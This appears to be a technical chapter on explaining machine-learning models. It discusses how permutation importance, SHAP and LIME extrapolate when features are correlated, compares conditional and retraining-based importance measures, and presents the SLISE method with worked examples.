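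Their use of "bias" assumes that the aim is to estimate the importance that the unknown true function would have. They contrast this with a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. An auditor can correctly measure how much worse a forest performs on shuffled rows by shuffling them, though Molnar and colleagues note that the model will probably never be used on such rows.

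For linear models, the published version also gives a slightly different result: the importance of a feature with a variance of 1 is $\beta_j^2$, without the factor of 2, and still doesn't depend on correlations between features. The factor disappears because the new definition averages the model's predictions over the shuffled values before computing the error, so the random scatter of those values no longer adds to the error.

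Hooker and colleagues also describe how the bias could distort feature selection. Analysts with many features sometimes train a forest, discard the least important features, and repeat until only a few are left. A group of correlated features that each add little can survive because their scores are inflated, while better predictors are discarded.

Hooker and Mentch looked for the same pattern in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. They trained a forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features both by the standard out-of-bag importance and by retraining. To retrain, they shuffled a feature, trained a new forest on the altered data, and measured how much less accurate it was than the original. The new forest learns that the shuffled column is useless, so this ranking doesn't rely on predictions for strange combinations of features. Many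 features ranked about the same both ways, but temperature appeared important by the standard measure and quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst using the standard ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

The bicycle data are weaker evidence of extrapolation than the simulation. Temperature lost importance after retraining because other columns gave the new forest much the same information. Retraining lowers a correlated feature's importance in this way even for a linear model that predicts correctly everywhere. The gap between the two rankings therefore reflects both extrapolation and a difference in what the rankings measure, and these effects can't be separated because the true function for the rentals is unknown.

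### A second run of the simulation

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. They again drew 2,000 observations, trained all three kinds of model, and averaged over 50 repetitions. With a correlation of 0.9 and ordinary shuffling, the forest's importance values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose, as they had in the original simulation, but the network's stayed near their values in the independent case, as did the linear model's.

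The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise, so no model could have done noticeably better. Because the network learned the linear function so closely, it probably continues that function into the corners without data too. The forest's mean squared error was 0.12. These figures suggest that a network's errors when extrapolating depend on how well that particular network fits, while those of trees come from the way they make predictions.

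Part of the disagreement may also come from the ranks that Hooker and Mentch reported. Five features tie at an importance of 0.167, so a 1% increase would place $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three. Overtaking $x_9$ takes a 44% increase, however, which a tie can't explain.

Borgonovo and colleagues measure all their results against a "ground truth" that could have been defined differently. They define it by drawing new values of a feature conditionally on the others, and under this definition the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. By that standard, the linear model's score for $x_1$ is five times too high under ordinary shuffling. But the model predicts almost perfectly at every shuffled point, so extrapolation can't explain the gap. A lower score under restricted permutation, which keeps the altered rows similar to real ones, is therefore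 not enough to show that the unrestricted score was wrong in the sense Hooker and colleagues meant.

### Houses with a price of minus one million dollars

Borgonovo and colleagues' second test, which is more conclusive, uses the Boston housing dataset. It has 506 entries with 13 features for predicting housing prices, which are in thousands of dollars and have a mean of 22.53 and a variance of 84.30. They trained a neural network, a random forest, and a linear regression with interaction terms, which are products of two features with their own coefficients. On held-out data, the regression explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for the network and 80% for the forest.

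For this regression, shuffling ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large lots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, and this increase is the feature's importance. Predicting the average price for every house would give a mean squared error of 84.3, so shuffling one feature made the predictions far worse than ignoring all thirteen features. Under the restricted permutation that Borgonovo and colleagues recommend, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, and the importance of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65.

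Theorem 1 does not apply here, because a regression with products of features is linear in its coefficients but not in its features. Suppose that areas with a lot of large-lot land always have crime rates close to zero. The product of the two features is then close to zero in every real row, so the data hardly constrain its coefficient. If shuffling pairs a zoning share of 80 with a crime rate of 50, the product is 4,000, and even a coefficient of 0.01 moves the predicted price by $40,000. The product has the same role as $x_1-x_2$ in the earlier example.

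SHAP ran into the same problem. House 63 has a market value of 8.8, and the regression predicted 6.0, a reasonable estimate, but the SHAP value of its property-tax rate was 448. The thirteen SHAP values have to add up to the prediction minus the average, about −16.5, so the other twelve must have summed to roughly −465. Borgonovo and colleagues examined the queries behind the explanation and found predictions as low as −1,000. We can tell this is wrong without knowing the true function, because it would mean paying somebody a million dollars to live in the house.

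It is harder to tell how much of the 220 for ZN was due to extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a second restricted method, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs. It gave 54, which is 75 times the figure from the first restricted method. Both figures are far below 220, but we would need a further argument for either method before treating its figure as correct.

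Restricting the permutation changed the forest's scores much less. A forest averages outcomes from the training data, so it can't predict a price outside the range it was trained on, however unusual the input. This limits the size of its errors, but they can still be harmful, as the simulation showed.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe the effect of extrapolation on the network as low, yet they report that ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of RAD, an index of access to highways, to about 300% above its restricted value. They may have meant the effect on the ranking, since the methods broadly agreed on which features mattered most. The 300% may not reflect extrapolation anyway. It means a ratio of four to one, and in their simulation a linear model with accurate predictions had a ratio of five to one for features with a correlation of 0.9.

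### Whether LIME extrapolates

Hooker and Mentch argued against methods that shuffle a feature or overwrite it across the whole dataset. They grouped LIME separately, with saliency, which takes the derivative of the model's output at a given case. They wrote that both use the model's behaviour close to observed cases and "do not suffer from extrapolation". Their reservation about local methods was instead that if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from all the data, a local explanation of any observed case will miss the jump. People who cite the 2019 text against LIME's sampling are therefore making a claim it doesn't make.

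The claim may still be right. It holds for saliency, because a derivative depends only on predictions in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the case. LIME's default procedure for tables is quite different. In the algorithm that Garreau and von Luxburg set out, the case being explained affects only the marks and weights, not how the program draws the queries. Because the bins are equally full and equally likely, the draws for each feature roughly follow its marginal distribution. This is close to shuffling every column of the training table independently, whereas permutation importance shuffles only one.

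When two features are correlated as in the simulation, fewer than one real case in 5,000 combines the lowest quarter of one feature with the highest quarter of the other. One in eight LIME queries has this combination, as does one in eight rows after shuffling $x_2$ for permutation importance, so by this measure the two methods make the model extrapolate equally often.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) likewise describes the default sample as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, but adds that the weighting counterbalances this. With the default settings, it does so only slightly. The LIME package's documentation gives the width $\nu$ as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns $d$, so a query that differs from the case in $m$ features has a weight of $\exp(-m/(1.125\,d))$. This weight is 1 for a query that matches the case in every bin and 0.41 for one that differs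 in every feature, however many features there are. For a table with 13 features, like the housing data, 25% of the queries fall into the case's own bin for any given feature, and the weighting raises that share to 26%.

A user can choose a smaller $\nu$, but this leaves very little data for fitting the surrogate. Of the default 5,000 queries, on average fewer than one matches the case in ten or more of the 13 features. The package also has an option, off by default, that draws numerical features from a normal distribution centred on the case instead of the column mean. This brings the queries closer to the case but still draws each feature separately, so it does not preserve the correlations.

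Distant queries don't distort LIME's explanation of a linear model because, as with Theorem 1, the model's predictions follow the same rule everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are then proportional to the model's own, and that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. The predictions of a forest trained on correlated features don't follow the same rule everywhere. In the example with $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, the forest's predictions vary with $x_2$ in the empty corners, where one in eight of LIME's queries lands, so part of the coefficient LIME reports for $x_2$ would come from predictions that hardly any real case receives.

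## How changing features independently loses their correlations

An explainer can give a misleading account of a model even if the model predicts correctly everywhere, including where it extrapolates. Suppose a model has learned to predict a firm's yearly profit by subtracting its costs from its revenue. It is correct even for a firm with the revenue of an oil company and the costs of a bakery. But among real firms, large revenues come with large costs. An explainer that changes the two features independently measures the model's behaviour in a population where they are unrelated, and where profits vary far more than among real firms.

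### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Let $x_1$ be a firm's revenue and $x_2$ its costs, each measured as the number of standard deviations from its average. We assume that one standard deviation is the same sum of money for both. Suppose each follows a standard normal distribution and their correlation is 0.9. Their difference then has a variance of $2(1-0.9)=0.2$, so in about 2.5% of real firms they differ by more than 1. Shuffling the revenue column removes the correlation and raises that variance to 2, so in about 48% of the resulting rows they differ by more than 1.

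An explainer could instead redraw each firm's revenue from its conditional distribution given the firm's costs, which is normal with mean $0.9x_2$ and variance $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

| | Real pairs | $x_1$ shuffled | $x_1$ redrawn given $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pairs differing by more than 1 | 2.5% | 48% | 2.5% |
| Mean squared change in $x_1$ | – | 2 | 0.38 |

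As in the proof of Theorem 1, the mean squared change is twice the variance of the distribution that the new value is drawn from. Shuffling draws the new value from the revenues of all firms, which have a variance of 1, while redrawing takes it from the revenues of firms with the same costs, which vary much less.

The profit model multiplies revenue by 1 and costs by −1, so shuffling either one raises its mean squared error by 2. Yet predicting the average profit for every firm, without knowing either figure, would give a mean squared error of only 0.2. Permutation importance therefore makes losing the revenue figure look ten times as bad as losing both figures. Shuffling one feature of the Boston housing data had a similarly absurd result, but that regression's predictions were wildly wrong, whereas the profit model's predictions are all right.

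The value of 2 measures how much profits would change if firms exchanged revenues but kept their own costs. It is a poor guide to how much revenue helps tell real firms apart.

Independent changes can also hide an effect. Let the model be $f=x_1x_2$, with the same two features. The partial dependence plot for $x_1$ sets it to some value $v$ in every row and averages $v\,x_2$. Since $x_2$ averages zero, the curve is flat, and so is the curve for $x_2$. In real cases, however, the two features usually have the same sign and a similar size, so the predictions are high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. The identity

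$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$$

makes this precise. In real pairs the last term averages only 0.1 and hardly varies, so the model is very nearly the sum of two U-shaped curves, neither of which appears in the partial dependence plots.

They do appear in Friedman's conditional version of the plot, which uses only rows where the feature has the value $v$ and here gives $0.9v^2$. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) uses the established name for this version, "marginal plot", but notes that the name is counter-intuitive for a plot based on the conditional distribution.

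### Counting unrealistic rows in two datasets

Independent sampling distorts a real table more when its features depend more strongly on one another. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) measured this distortion for two well-known datasets. They built rows by drawing each feature's value independently from its own column, and counted a row as "realistic" if at least one row in the dataset was similar to it on every feature. Two values were similar if they lay within a chosen distance of each other.

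Real rows can fail this test too, because a small dataset has gaps. Mase and colleagues therefore held back 10%, 20% or 30% of the data and counted how many of those rows passed as realistic when compared with the rest. The table gives averages over 100 runs at a distance threshold of 0.2.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Realistic when held out | Realistic when sampled independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
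| Titanic passengers | 1,045 | 6 | 90–96% | 86% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | over 90% | about 13% |

In the Titanic data, independent sampling did only slightly worse than real data. Most of the combinations it produced of class, sex, age, fare and number of relatives aboard resembled some actual passenger. In the housing data, nearly seven in eight sampled rows resembled none of the 506 real entries.

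Mase and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger number of features and partly to strong patterns among them. For example, some of the 506 entries have a high crime rate and others have a large share of land zoned for large lots, but none has both. The number of features can't explain the result by itself, because if the thirteen features were independent, sampling them separately would produce rows from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and about as many would pass the test. Additional features matter because they add dependencies that separate sampling can break.

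These percentages apply most directly to explainers that sample every column separately, as LIME does by default. Permutation importance shuffles only one column at a time, so fewer of its rows would fail. When SHAP uses real background rows, each query mixes the values of only two people.

Mase and colleagues also measured how much unrealistic queries contribute to the Shapley values for one Titanic passenger. The contribution was substantial when the absent features took their values from a single average passenger, whose sex is a fraction. Unrealistic queries mattered much less when every passenger served as background in turn, and sex and class would still have ranked as the top two features if that contribution had been reassigned to other features. For one entry in the housing data, unrealistic queries again contributed substantially when the average row was the background, this time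 entirely because of the combinations of feature values.

This definition is rough. It would count the impossible patient whose minimum oxygen saturation is just above the average as realistic, and reject a possible person who has no close match in the table. Changing the threshold changes both percentages. The comparison with held-out rows is more informative than either percentage alone, because it applies the same test to both kinds of row.

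### Redrawing a feature, or training without it

Hooker and Mentch compare four measures of importance that avoid pairing a feature with unrelated values of the others and then asking the original model to predict:

- **Conditional importance.** Redraw the feature from its conditional distribution given the others, and measure how much the model's error rises.
- **Dropped-variable importance.** Delete the feature, train a new model on the rest, and compare its error with the original model's.
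- **Permute-and-relearn importance.** Shuffle the feature, retrain, and compare the two models on the original rows, as Hooker and Mentch did for the bicycle rentals.
- **Condition-and-relearn importance.** Do the same with a redrawn feature in place of a shuffled one.

Shuffling a column and retraining the model is much like deleting the column, but it keeps the number of inputs the same. This makes the predictions of the original and retrained models easier to compare statistically.

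Theorem 2 in the 2019 text shows what the four measures have in common when the model is linear and fitted by least squares, and the features depend on one another linearly. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the part of $x_{ij}$ that a linear regression on the other features fails to predict. Then, apart from small sampling terms,

$$VI_j^{\text{retrained}}\approx\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2,\qquad VI_j^{\text{conditional}}\approx2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\operatorname{var}(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,-j})$$

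where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of row $i$. The expression on the left holds for all three measures that involve retraining. (The theorem as printed has a factor of 2 in front of only one of them, but its proof gives all three the same value.) Under ordinary shuffling, Theorem 1 had the feature's total variation in this place. Here only the variation that the other features leave unexplained counts.

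To prove the result for a dropped feature, we split $x_{ij}$ into the part that the other features predict and the remainder $\delta_{ij}$. Without the feature, the new model can still reproduce $\hat\beta_j$ times the predictable part with different coefficients on the other features, so it loses only $\hat\beta_j\delta_{ij}$. Because $\delta_{ij}$ is uncorrelated with the remaining features and with the original model's errors, the cross terms sum to zero, and the squared error rises by $\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2$.

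A shuffled or redrawn column adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other columns provide. A new model trained with it therefore gives it a coefficient close to zero and makes almost the same predictions as it would without the column. Conditional importance is twice as large because the original model still multiplies the redrawn value by $\hat\beta_j$, so the error comes from the difference between the old and new draws of the remainder.

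If the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, with the same pair of features as before, dropping $x_1$ and retraining raises the mean squared error by 0.19, redrawing it raises the error by 0.38, and shuffling it raises the error by 2. At a correlation of 0.99, dropping $x_1$ would raise the error by only 0.02, although its coefficient would still be 1. Correlated features lose importance when they are dropped or redrawn because they carry much of the same information, and these two methods measure only what a feature adds to the rest. A feature also loses importance if several others together predict it well, even if no single one is closely correlated with it.

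Hooker and Mentch computed all four measures in their ten-feature simulation, on ten datasets of 200 observations. Apart from random variation, the measures ranked the features in the same order for forests, networks and linear models. A correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowered their ranks, whereas ordinary shuffling had raised them in the forests and networks.

The two methods rank $x_1$ very differently. The conditional importance that Borgonovo and colleagues calculated puts it below $x_7$, a feature with half its coefficient, whereas shuffling often put it above $x_9$. Only the high rank involves extrapolation errors. The low rank is correct for conditional importance, which is a different quantity, and neither method gives the order of the coefficients.

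Hooker and Mentch call the loss of importance a compensation effect and point out that the theorem suggests a correction, dividing the measured importance by the unexplained variation. In the example, 0.19 divided by 0.19 restores the squared coefficient of 1. But the correction is exact only for linear models, and it amplifies errors most when features are highly correlated, which is when it is most needed. At a correlation of 0.99, it multiplies any error in the measured importance by about 50.

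Three of the four measures require training a new model for every feature, which is impossible for someone who can only query a finished model. They also measure how well the learning algorithm performs without the feature, rather than how the existing model uses it. The fourth, conditional importance, examines the existing model but requires the conditional distribution. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this distribution exactly because they had designed the simulation, and they expect this to be possible very rarely in practice.

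### Unimportant one at a time

When features compensate for each other, a whole group of useful features can look dispensable. If the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, losing either feature raises the expected squared error by 0.19. Losing both raises it by the variance of their sum, $1+1+2\times0.9=3.8$, which is ten times the sum of the two separate increases.

Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features jointly and then retraining, the most reliable check for this effect that they know of. If no other feature is correlated with the pair, the joint importance in a linear model is

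$$\sum_i\big(\hat\beta_1(x_{i1}-\bar x_1)+\hat\beta_2(x_{i2}-\bar x_2)\big)^2$$

which, they add, none of the single-feature measures can recover. The profit model shows why.

| Outcome | Shuffle either feature | Drop either and retrain | Drop both and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The score for a single feature depends on the square of its coefficient, so coefficients of −1 and 1 give the same score. The joint score adds the two features' contributions before squaring, so correlated features reinforce each other when their coefficients have the same sign and nearly cancel when the signs are opposite.

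The practical danger is discarding several low-scoring features at once. An analyst who removed every feature with a score below 0.5 would discard both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lose nearly all ability to predict their sum. Removing one feature and then scoring the rest again avoids this. After $x_1$ is removed, the new model gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 1.9, and the importance of $x_2$ rises from 0.19 to 3.61.

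Removing features in pairs is not always enough, because if three features carry nearly the same information, the third makes up for the loss of any two. The thirteen features of the housing data form 78 pairs but more than 8,000 groups of all sizes, and each group would need its own retrained model. An analyst therefore needs some prior idea of which features belong together, for example from a table of their correlations.

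### Doubling the rentals between 15 and 18 degrees

Redrawing, retraining and using only observed rows all keep implausible pairs away from the model. Björklund and colleagues want explanations to preserve the correlations in the data, and they cite Tan and colleagues on this subject. The experiment they cite is only about how an explanation spreads an effect over two correlated features.

Tan and colleagues study several explainers that describe a model as a sum of curves, one for each feature. They obtain one kind by distillation, which means training a simple "student" model to reproduce the predictions of the black-box "teacher". The student consists of a constant $h_0$ and a curve $h_j$ for every feature, chosen to minimise

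$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(f(x_i)-h_0-\sum_jh_j(x_{ij})\Big)^2$$

over the training rows. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the same work, emphasise that the teacher only has to label a training set, without repeated probing. Fitted in this way, the student is a surrogate based on observed data, and its training involves no implausible combinations at all.

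To see how distillation handles correlation, Tan and colleagues altered a bicycle rental dataset with 12 features, including the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, without changing either feature. They trained a neural network on the altered data and distilled the network.

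Tan and colleagues say the new curves should ideally match the old ones except for an abrupt bump in the temperature curve, but a bump also appeared in the curve for feeling temperature. They made a similar change for humidity, whose strongest correlation with any other feature is 0.346, by adding 1 to the outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65. According to the earlier version, the student recovered that bump as expected. They conclude that additive explanations distribute effects across correlated features, so one can't analyse such features separately.

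There are two possible reasons for the second bump. The network may have learned to use both temperatures, since either one shows fairly well whether a day falls within the altered range. In that case, the explanation is right about the network, and only the expectation of a single bump was wrong. Or the network may rely on the temperature alone, and the student may have split the effect between two curves that fit almost equally well. Tan and colleagues do not report a test that would decide between these. The obvious test is to change one temperature, hold the other fixed and watch the network's predictions, but real-data explainers avoid that kind of query.

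The experiment gives little support to the claim about real data. It doesn't compare observed rows with rows whose features were changed independently, and the explanation that spread the bump over two features came from observed rows. The experiment shows only that correlations in the data can influence an explanation.

A comparison in the earlier version seems more relevant. Using 42,506 loans, Tan and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's summed curves reproduced a network's predictions. The typical error was 1.74 for one of the distilled students, 3.85 for partial dependence and 4.83 for averaged SHAP values. But only the student is trained to minimise this error, so it would probably have had the lowest error even if the features had been independent.

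### Dividing credit between correlated features

Even when every query is realistic, an explainer needs a rule for dividing credit between correlated features, and methods that preserve the same correlation use different rules. For the model $f=x_1+x_2$, again with a correlation of 0.9, conditional importance gives each feature only 0.38 because it leaves out most of what the two features share. A joint shuffle, which keeps each pair of values together, gives the pair 7.6.

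Marginal plots have the opposite problem. They use only observed rows, and each has a slope of 1.9 because a case with a high $x_1$ usually has a high $x_2$ as well. Adding the two curves gives $1.9(x_1+x_2)$, nearly twice the actual prediction, because both include the shared part. A linear surrogate fitted to the same rows by least squares has slopes of 1 and 1, the same as the model's. Tan and colleagues observe that partial dependence also recovers the parts of an additive function, while marginal plots do so only for independent features. Partial dependence therefore gives the correct slopes for this model, even though it breaks the correlation.

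The surrogate's explanation is also less reliable than it looks. The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.988, so a surrogate that used $2x_1$ and ignored $x_2$ would have a mean squared error of only 0.024, or 0.6% of the variance of the model's predictions. In shuffled rows the error would be 2, as large as the variance of the predictions, so the surrogate would be easy to tell apart from the model. On real rows, a rule that favours short explanations could easily choose this surrogate, which omits a feature that the model uses as much as the other.

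## Fitting a local explanation to existing data points: SLISE

A linear surrogate fitted to every observed row describes a model's average behaviour, which may differ a lot from its behaviour around any single case. LIME makes its surrogate local by weighting invented rows, whereas SLISE (Sparse Linear Subset Explanations) uses only existing ones. It looks for the linear rule that exactly reproduces the model's prediction for the case being explained and fits as many other rows as possible, ignoring the rows that don't fit.

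The idea comes from robust regression, which fits a line to data that contain outliers. Ordinary least squares can fail badly on such data because a single extreme value can pull the line anywhere. In *Sparse Robust Regression for Explaining Classifiers* (2019), Björklund, Henelius and colleagues developed a robust method and noticed that it could also explain black-box models. In that use, the outliers are the rows where the model follows a different pattern from the one around the case being explained.

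### From predictions to a linear rule

SLISE builds an explanation in five steps:

1. It takes a set of existing rows and the model's prediction for each. It doesn't need the true outcomes, so the rows can be new and unlabelled.
2. If the predictions are probabilities, it replaces each probability $p$ with its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.84 becomes 1.66. Logits can take any value, so a linear rule for them never implies a probability below 0 or above 1.
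3. If the features have different units, the user first puts them on a common scale, for example by subtracting each feature's median and dividing by its typical distance from the median.
4. It subtracts the case's own features and prediction from every row. The case now lies at zero, so every linear rule without a constant term passes through it.
5. It searches for the coefficients $\alpha$ that minimise a loss.

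With $r_i=y_i-\alpha^\top x_i$ for the rule's error on row $i$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\varepsilon^2-r_i^2)\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n}-\varepsilon^2\right)+\lambda_1\sum_j|\alpha_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\alpha_j^2$$

The function $H$ is 1 when its argument is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise, so a row counts only if the rule's error on it is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each row that counts lowers the loss by $\varepsilon^2$, less a small amount for its error. These amounts add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$ over the whole dataset, so they can never outweigh the gain from fitting one more row. *Robust regression via error tolerance* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2022) uses this to prove that, if the penalties are ignored, minimising the loss maximises the number of rows that fit. The errors affect only the choice between rules that fit the same number of rows.

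The $\lambda_1$ term is the LASSO penalty, which shortens the explanation by setting some coefficients to exactly zero. The $\lambda_2$ term is the ridge penalty, which spreads weight over correlated features. The explanation consists of the coefficients and the list of rows that the rule fits.

In one example from Björklund and colleagues (2023), a random forest predicted a fuel efficiency of 20.8 miles per gallon for a car. The local explanation gave weight a coefficient of −0.382. In normalised units, the car's weight was 0.918 below the median, which added 0.351 to the prediction. The number of cylinders also had a sizeable coefficient, −0.198, but it added nothing because the car had the median number.

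### Six points and two tolerances

Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and predicts 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 at $x=0$, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. We want to explain the prediction at $x=1$, without penalties. The candidate rules all pass through the point $(1, 1)$ and differ only in slope. The table gives the errors of three of them.

| $x$ | Prediction | Error, slope 1 | Error, slope 0.8 | Error, slope 0.73 |
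|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.91 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, slope 1 fits the first four points. Slope 0.73 also fits four points, including $x=4$ instead of $x=3$, and SLISE chooses slope 1 only because its errors are smaller. With a tolerance of 0.5, slope 1 still fits four points but slope 0.8 fits five, so the explanation changes to slope 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.75, slope 0.65 fits all six.

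The slope of 1 describes the rising part of the model exactly but doesn't apply beyond $x=3$. The slope of 0.8 applies to more of the data but is slightly wrong for nearly all of it. The user has to decide how much error is acceptable, and this decision affects both the coefficients and the number of rows the explanation covers.

### Searching for the largest subset

With one feature, the search is easy. At a tolerance of 0.3, slopes from 0.85 to 1.15 fit the data point at $x=3$, and slopes from 0.57 to 0.77 fit the one at $x=4$. A program only has to find the slope that fits the most data points. With $d$ features, the coefficients that fit a data point form a slab in $d$-dimensional space, and $n$ slabs can divide that space into a number of regions that grows like $n^d$. For images with hundreds of pixels, there are too many regions to check.

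Björklund and colleagues prove that there is probably no general shortcut, because the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size. The proof starts from a long list of linear equations that can't all be true together. Finding the solution that satisfies as many of them as possible is known to be NP-hard, and even getting close to the maximum is hard. A program that could always minimise the SLISE loss without penalties would also solve this problem, since fitting a row with no error is the same as satisfying an equation. (The proof sets the tolerance to exactly zero, which makes the loss zero for every rule, so the argument really needs a tiny positive tolerance.)

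SLISE therefore approximates the solution by graduated optimisation, which solves an easy version of the problem and makes it harder in steps. It replaces the on-off function $H$ with a smooth curve:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\varepsilon^2-r_i^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the curve gives every row a weight of one half, so the task reduces to ordinary LASSO regression. The algorithm then raises $\beta$ and solves the problem again, starting from the previous solution. As the curve steepens, rows with large errors gradually lose their weight, until the curve works like the on-off function. The algorithm uses a bound on how much the loss can change between two values of $\beta$ to set the size of each step. The time per iteration is proportional to the number of rows times the number of features.

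The result is guaranteed only to be a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves. In the six-point example at a tolerance of 0.3, the slope of 0.73 is a local optimum, so a search that reached it would stop there. *Robust regression via error tolerance* compares four ways of choosing the starting point. On most datasets the choice made little difference, but in one constructed example three of the four starts lay near a cluster of outliers, and searches from those three never moved away from it. The recommended method fits a rule to each of 500 small random groups of rows and starts from the best one. Because the groups are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations.

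### In what sense the explanation is local

SLISE includes a row in the subset if the rule fits it, regardless of the row's distance from the case, so the subset can contain distant rows and leave out near neighbours. The explanation is local in that the rule is exact at the case and applies only to a stated part of the data, though that part can be large. For their experiments, Björklund and colleagues tuned the tolerance so that a global rule fitted about half of each dataset.

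Leaving out distance has an advantage, because a good distance measure is hard to define. LIME's treats a retired child as closer to Anna than an ordinary pensioner is. But if distant rows outnumber the neighbours, they can determine the explanation. For example, we can add a second row at $x=0$ with a prediction of 0 to the same six points, and explain the prediction at $x=4$ with a tolerance of 0.3. The predictions at $x=3$, 4 and 5 are all 3, so a flat rule fits those three rows perfectly. But a rule with a slope of 0.73 fits four rows within the tolerance: the case itself, the row at $x=1$ and both rows at $x=0$. SLISE therefore selects the sloping rule, and a user would wrongly conclude that the prediction rises with $x$ around $x=4$, where the model is flat.

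The list of rows helps to detect such failures. Here, a user who checked it would see that it leaves out both of the case's nearest neighbours, but a user who read only the coefficients would miss the problem. Björklund and colleagues mention adding distance-based weights to SLISE as possible future work. Cohort Shapley, another explainer that uses real data, does select rows by their similarity to the case.

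### When the choice of rows changes the answer

An example in the 2019 paper shows how the data influence an explanation even when the model is simple. In this example, a classifier uses two features, age and education, to estimate the probability that a person has a high income.

| | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Old | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Education has the larger effect in this table, and LIME ranks it as the more important feature. Björklund and colleagues suppose the dataset comes from a university department, where hardly anyone has a low level of education. Education then barely distinguishes the people in the data, and the researchers report that SLISE selects age instead.

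This result depends on the LASSO penalty. The classifier is a logistic regression, so in logits a rule with coefficients of 1.26 for age and 1.73 for education fits every row exactly. Without a penalty, SLISE would return that rule, with education first. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the department has 100 people, of whom 55 are old and highly educated, 40 are young and highly educated, and 5 are old with a low education. Dropping education from the rule leaves 5 rows unfitted, which raises the loss by 0.05, but it reduces the penalty by about $1.6\lambda_1$. Dropping age would leave 40 rows unfitted. For any $\lambda_1$ between about 0.03 and 0.34, SLISE therefore keeps age and drops education. The explanation fits 95 of the 100 people but omits the feature with the larger coefficient in the model.

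Something similar happened with a real classifier of film reviews. LIME's explanation of one review emphasised the word "street", which had a positive coefficient in the model but occurred in only 2.6% of the reviews. SLISE's explanation emphasised "great", "fun" and "enjoy".

Users can also change the rows on purpose. Björklund and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and explained why it classified one image as a 2. SLISE gave every pixel a coefficient, using a set of images of which half were 2s. The clearest features were a dark horizontal line at the bottom and an empty area in the middle. The researchers then repeated the explanation with only 2s and 3s in the data. The left side became less important because both digits have few dark pixels there, while the centre and right became more important because 3s have more ink there. The new explanation showed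 why the image was a 2 rather than a 3, instead of why it was a 2 rather than any other digit.

This only works if the subset contains both kinds of digit. If it held only images that the network confidently classifies as 2s, the network's output would hardly vary, and the rule couldn't show what separates a 2 from other digits. The list of rows was again informative, because it left out 2s written like a Z and 6s written like an L, for which the explanation did not hold.

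To test their understanding, Björklund and colleagues drew an image with little more than a horizontal line at the bottom. The network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2. This supports the explanation, but they had queried the network with an image unlike any digit in the data, which SLISE itself would never do.

### Particle jets

The clearest reason not to invent inputs comes from particle physics. When protons collide at high energy, quarks and gluons fly out and turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Detectors record only the jets, and physicists want to know whether a quark or a gluon produced each one. Gluons tend to radiate more, so their jets are usually wider and contain more particles. In quark jets, a few particles tend to carry most of the energy.

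Björklund and colleagues trained a neural network on jets from simulated collisions. Changing a jet's features independently could produce a jet that violates the conservation of energy. The network was not trained on such jets, so the researchers expect its output for them to be "more or less random". Existing jets already obey the laws of physics, whereas a program that generated only valid jets would need detailed physics or another machine-learning model, which would itself need explaining.

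They explain why the network gave one jet an 84% probability of coming from a quark. Two measures of the jet's narrowness added the most to the logit, 0.730 and 0.546. Its high momentum and the concentration of its energy in a few particles added 0.359 and 0.256. One of the paper's authors, a particle physicist, confirms that all of this agrees with the theory.

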